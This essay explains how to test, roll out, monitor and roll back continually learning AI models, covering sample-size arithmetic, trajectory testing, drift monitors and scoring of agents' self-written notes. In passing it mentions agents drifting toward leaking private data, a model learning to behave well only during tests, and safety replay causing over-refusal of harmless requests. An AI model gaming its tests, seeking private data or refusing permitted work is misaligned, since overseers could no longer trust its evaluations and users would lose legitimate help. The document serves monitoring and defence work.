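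The engineers then test the new version on cases they keep out of training. They compare it with the current version and the original, and count the cases that have got worse as well as the average score. *ContinualDrive* does this for driving planners and repeats the training with a different random start, which helps to separate the effect of an update from luck. According to the paper, none of the three earlier driving benchmarks it compared did any of these things.

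A locked test gradually loses its value if engineers use it to choose between versions. Suppose twenty versions are all 95% accurate and make their mistakes independently. On 1,000 test cases, the luckiest will typically score about 96.3%. If the engineers pick that version, they will expect an improvement that doesn't exist. They should choose with one set of cases and keep another for the final check.

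If the version passes, it runs beside the old one for a while. Both read the same X-rays, but doctors see only the old version's answers, so a mistake by the new one harms nobody. Radiologists examine the cases on which the two disagree. (This doesn't work as well for a lift controller, because the new version's choices would have changed where the cars were. Its engineers would need a simulator.)

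Next, the company releases the new version for 5% of X-rays, or 300 a day. If it is two percentage points less accurate than the old one, it will make six extra mistakes a day, rather than the 120 extra it would make if it read every image. The company should choose these 300 at random, because patients at any one hospital might be easier or harder to diagnose than the rest.

During this stage, staff monitor accuracy, complaints and the number of alarms, both overall and for each hospital. They should decide beforehand which results will halt the release. If random variation triggers a false warning in 5% of daily checks, thirty checks have a 79% chance of producing at least one. The company can use a stricter threshold for repeated checks, but it will then take longer to notice real faults.

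Finally, somebody must be able to restore the old version quickly. The company should keep it ready to run, along with any memory files that belong to it, and practise the switch. Restoring the old version doesn't correct the diagnoses the newer one has already made, so the company also needs a record of which version read each X-ray. Doctors can then recheck the affected patients.

### How long it takes to check an update

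A fall in accuracy from 95% to 93% means 40% more mistakes, since the program now gets seven cases in a hundred wrong instead of five. Even so, it is surprisingly hard to detect. The number of cases that each version has to read is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false warning to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall (80% power). With accuracies of 0.95 and 0.93, the result is 7.84 × 0.1126 / 0.0004, or about 2,200 cases per version.

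The company also has to know the right answers. If radiologists can label 300 cases a day for each version, the check takes more than seven days:

| Fall from 95% to | Cases per version | Days at 300 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 430 | 1.4 |
| 92% | 1,060 | 3.5 |
| 93% | 2,210 | 7.4 |
| 94% | 8,150 | 27 |
| 94.8% | 190,000 | 632 |

Daily updates can't be checked this way, because in a single day the company could reliably detect only a fall to about 89%. Ten updates that each lost 0.2 points would together cause the two-point fall, but no practical test would catch any one of them. The engineers have to compare the latest version with the original, and slow the updates down enough to make that comparison.

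Running both versions on the same X-rays shortens the check. Suppose the old version is right and the new one wrong on 3% of all cases, and the reverse is true on 1%. Accuracy again falls by two points, but the cases that both versions get right or both get wrong no longer add noise. About 780 cases are now enough, and each needs only one label, so the check takes less than three days at 300 labels a day.

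The labels may also arrive late. A lender, for example, may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and a faster computer won't help it approve updates any sooner.

### Testing a course of change

An agent that learns separately for each user makes this kind of testing harder, because there is no longer one new version to test. In her slides *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Chan imagines that every Fortune 500 company has its own model and updates it every minute, which would produce 720,000 versions a day.

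*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) proposed testing how an agent develops instead of testing a single version. Before release, testers would put many copies through months of simulated work. Some copies would meet ordinary users, others would meet users trying to corrupt them, and some would choose their own tasks. At intervals, the testers would switch off learning and measure what each copy could do and how it tended to behave.

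These histories would also provide training data for a monitor, a program that predicts how a working agent will change. If the monitor predicted that an agent would soon start leaking customers' details, the operator could stop the agent's learning before any leak occurred.

The company would be testing a way of learning, so it wouldn't have to repeat all the tests after every update. But testing would still be expensive. With 300 histories of 200 sessions each, at a dollar a session, the simulations alone would cost $60,000. If none went wrong, the company could be 95% confident, by the rule of 3/n, that no more than 1% of such histories would. For a product with a million users, that could still mean 10,000 badly behaved agents. The result also depends on how closely the simulated users resemble real ones.

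Pacchiardi and colleagues point out two deeper obstacles. First, small differences may grow. Suppose two copies differ by 0.001 percentage points in how often they refuse harmful requests. If the gap grows by 10% in each session, it will be almost 14 points after 100 sessions, and predicting this would have required measuring the agents with impossible precision. Second, an agent may have several stable ways of behaving. Every simulated copy might settle into a good one, while a rare series of requests leads a real agent into a bad one, where it stays.

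The paper recommends designing agents to avoid these problems. A developer could choose a learning rule that makes copies with slightly different histories end up behaving alike, cap how much experience an agent accumulates, or pause its learning when the monitor's predictions become unreliable. The paper offers an argument but no experiments, so it is still unknown whether current agents are predictable enough for this to work.

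Existing tests of learning agents mostly measure whether the agent becomes more useful. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) gives a system a series of related problems and sometimes changes the rules, so a system does well only if it uses its earlier experience and adapts. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) warns that a higher score on one task doesn't prove lasting learning. The agent also has to retain the improvement despite delay and interference, apply it to new tasks, and revise what it learned when the facts change. A buyer should look for all of these abilities, but an agent could pass every such test and still have become less honest.

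### Cheaper checks between full tests

Full safety tests cost too much to run after every update, so Chan lists some cheaper checks. One is a small program that monitors the model's internal activity for signs of harmful requests or answers. Another checks that two answers agree when they should. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws the same way by day and by night, and testers can check this even after the laws have changed. Chan notes that nobody has applied these methods to models that keep learning and that the methods probably aren't enough.

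The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative would like to check whether the parts of a network that make it refuse harmful requests are still intact. If researchers could identify fifty such parts, a program could inspect them after every update and might detect damage before the network's behaviour changed. But current methods describe a network at one moment, and researchers don't yet have mature methods for tracking those parts as the network learns.

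A model that learns during frequent testing may learn to recognise the tests and behave well only during them. Testers can avoid teaching it directly by testing a copy with learning switched off and then deleting the copy. Test questions can still leak into training data by other routes, so testers need new questions from time to time.

### Renewing the model's character

Developers use character training to give a chatbot steady traits, such as honesty and concern for the user. Some AI safety researchers want to make these traits harder for later training to override. A developer could also repeat character training at intervals while an agent keeps learning.

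Nobody has shown that this works over months of real use. The closest evidence comes from Alssum and colleagues, who found that replaying safety examples protected their models but made them refuse more harmless requests. According to Chan, the full stage of training that gives a model its desired behaviour is too expensive to repeat continually. Even at $20,000 per model, a company with 500 separate models would pay $10 million for each round.

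Repeated character training is also less useful for an agent that learns by writing notes. Its weights haven't changed since release, so there is nothing in them to restore, and the operator has to look at the notes instead.

### Updates that people can read

The same researchers prefer agents to keep as much of their learning as possible in text that people can read, edit and delete. Biddulph and Carroll (2026) describe one method, in which a second model studies an agent's graded answers and writes better instructions for it, so anyone can read what the agent has learned. However, this improves performance less than training the weights does, and a single set of instructions may not have room for every useful lesson.

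A company that also needs weight updates could keep the tested model running beside the learning one. The learning model would write each answer until its wording moved too far from what the tested model would have written, and then the tested model would take over. This would directly limit how far each answer could move from the tested model's, but the proposal is untested. It also requires running two models, and a very short answer could be harmful before the tested model takes over.

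Someone has to read all the text the agents write, which takes nearly 17 hours a day if 100 agents each write 20 notes a day and each note takes half a minute to read. *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents* (Leshin, Shah and Timmis, 2026) describes a method that automates part of this reading. It turns the old and new versions of an instruction file into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then uses the difference to score whether the edit makes the agent more likely to seek passwords and other private data.

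On 68 edits, the method was correct about the direction of the change 91.2% of the time. A simple search for suspicious words was correct 63.2% of the time, and the language model GPT-5.4 was correct every time. Leshin and colleagues recommend a language model when a mistake would be serious. Their own method is faster and always gives the same edit the same score, which makes its decisions easier to audit. But if GPT-5.4 could check an edit for two cents, checking all 2,000 daily notes would cost $40 a day, so few companies would need to accept the other method's lower accuracy.

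The test was also easier than real use. The researchers wrote the edits themselves, and each one clearly made the agent either more likely or less likely to seek private data, while most real edits do neither. If one edit in 1,000 is harmful and a checker wrongly flags 5% of the others, staff will read about 50 harmless edits for each harmful one. That is still much better than reading all 1,000, provided that the checker catches the harmful one.

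Even a person who reads every note may not foresee how it will affect the agent's behavior, as with the coding agent whose notes made it refuse fewer malicious requests. An operator should repeat the safety tests whenever the notes change substantially, and require a person's approval for any note that gives the agent access to money, passwords or other machines.
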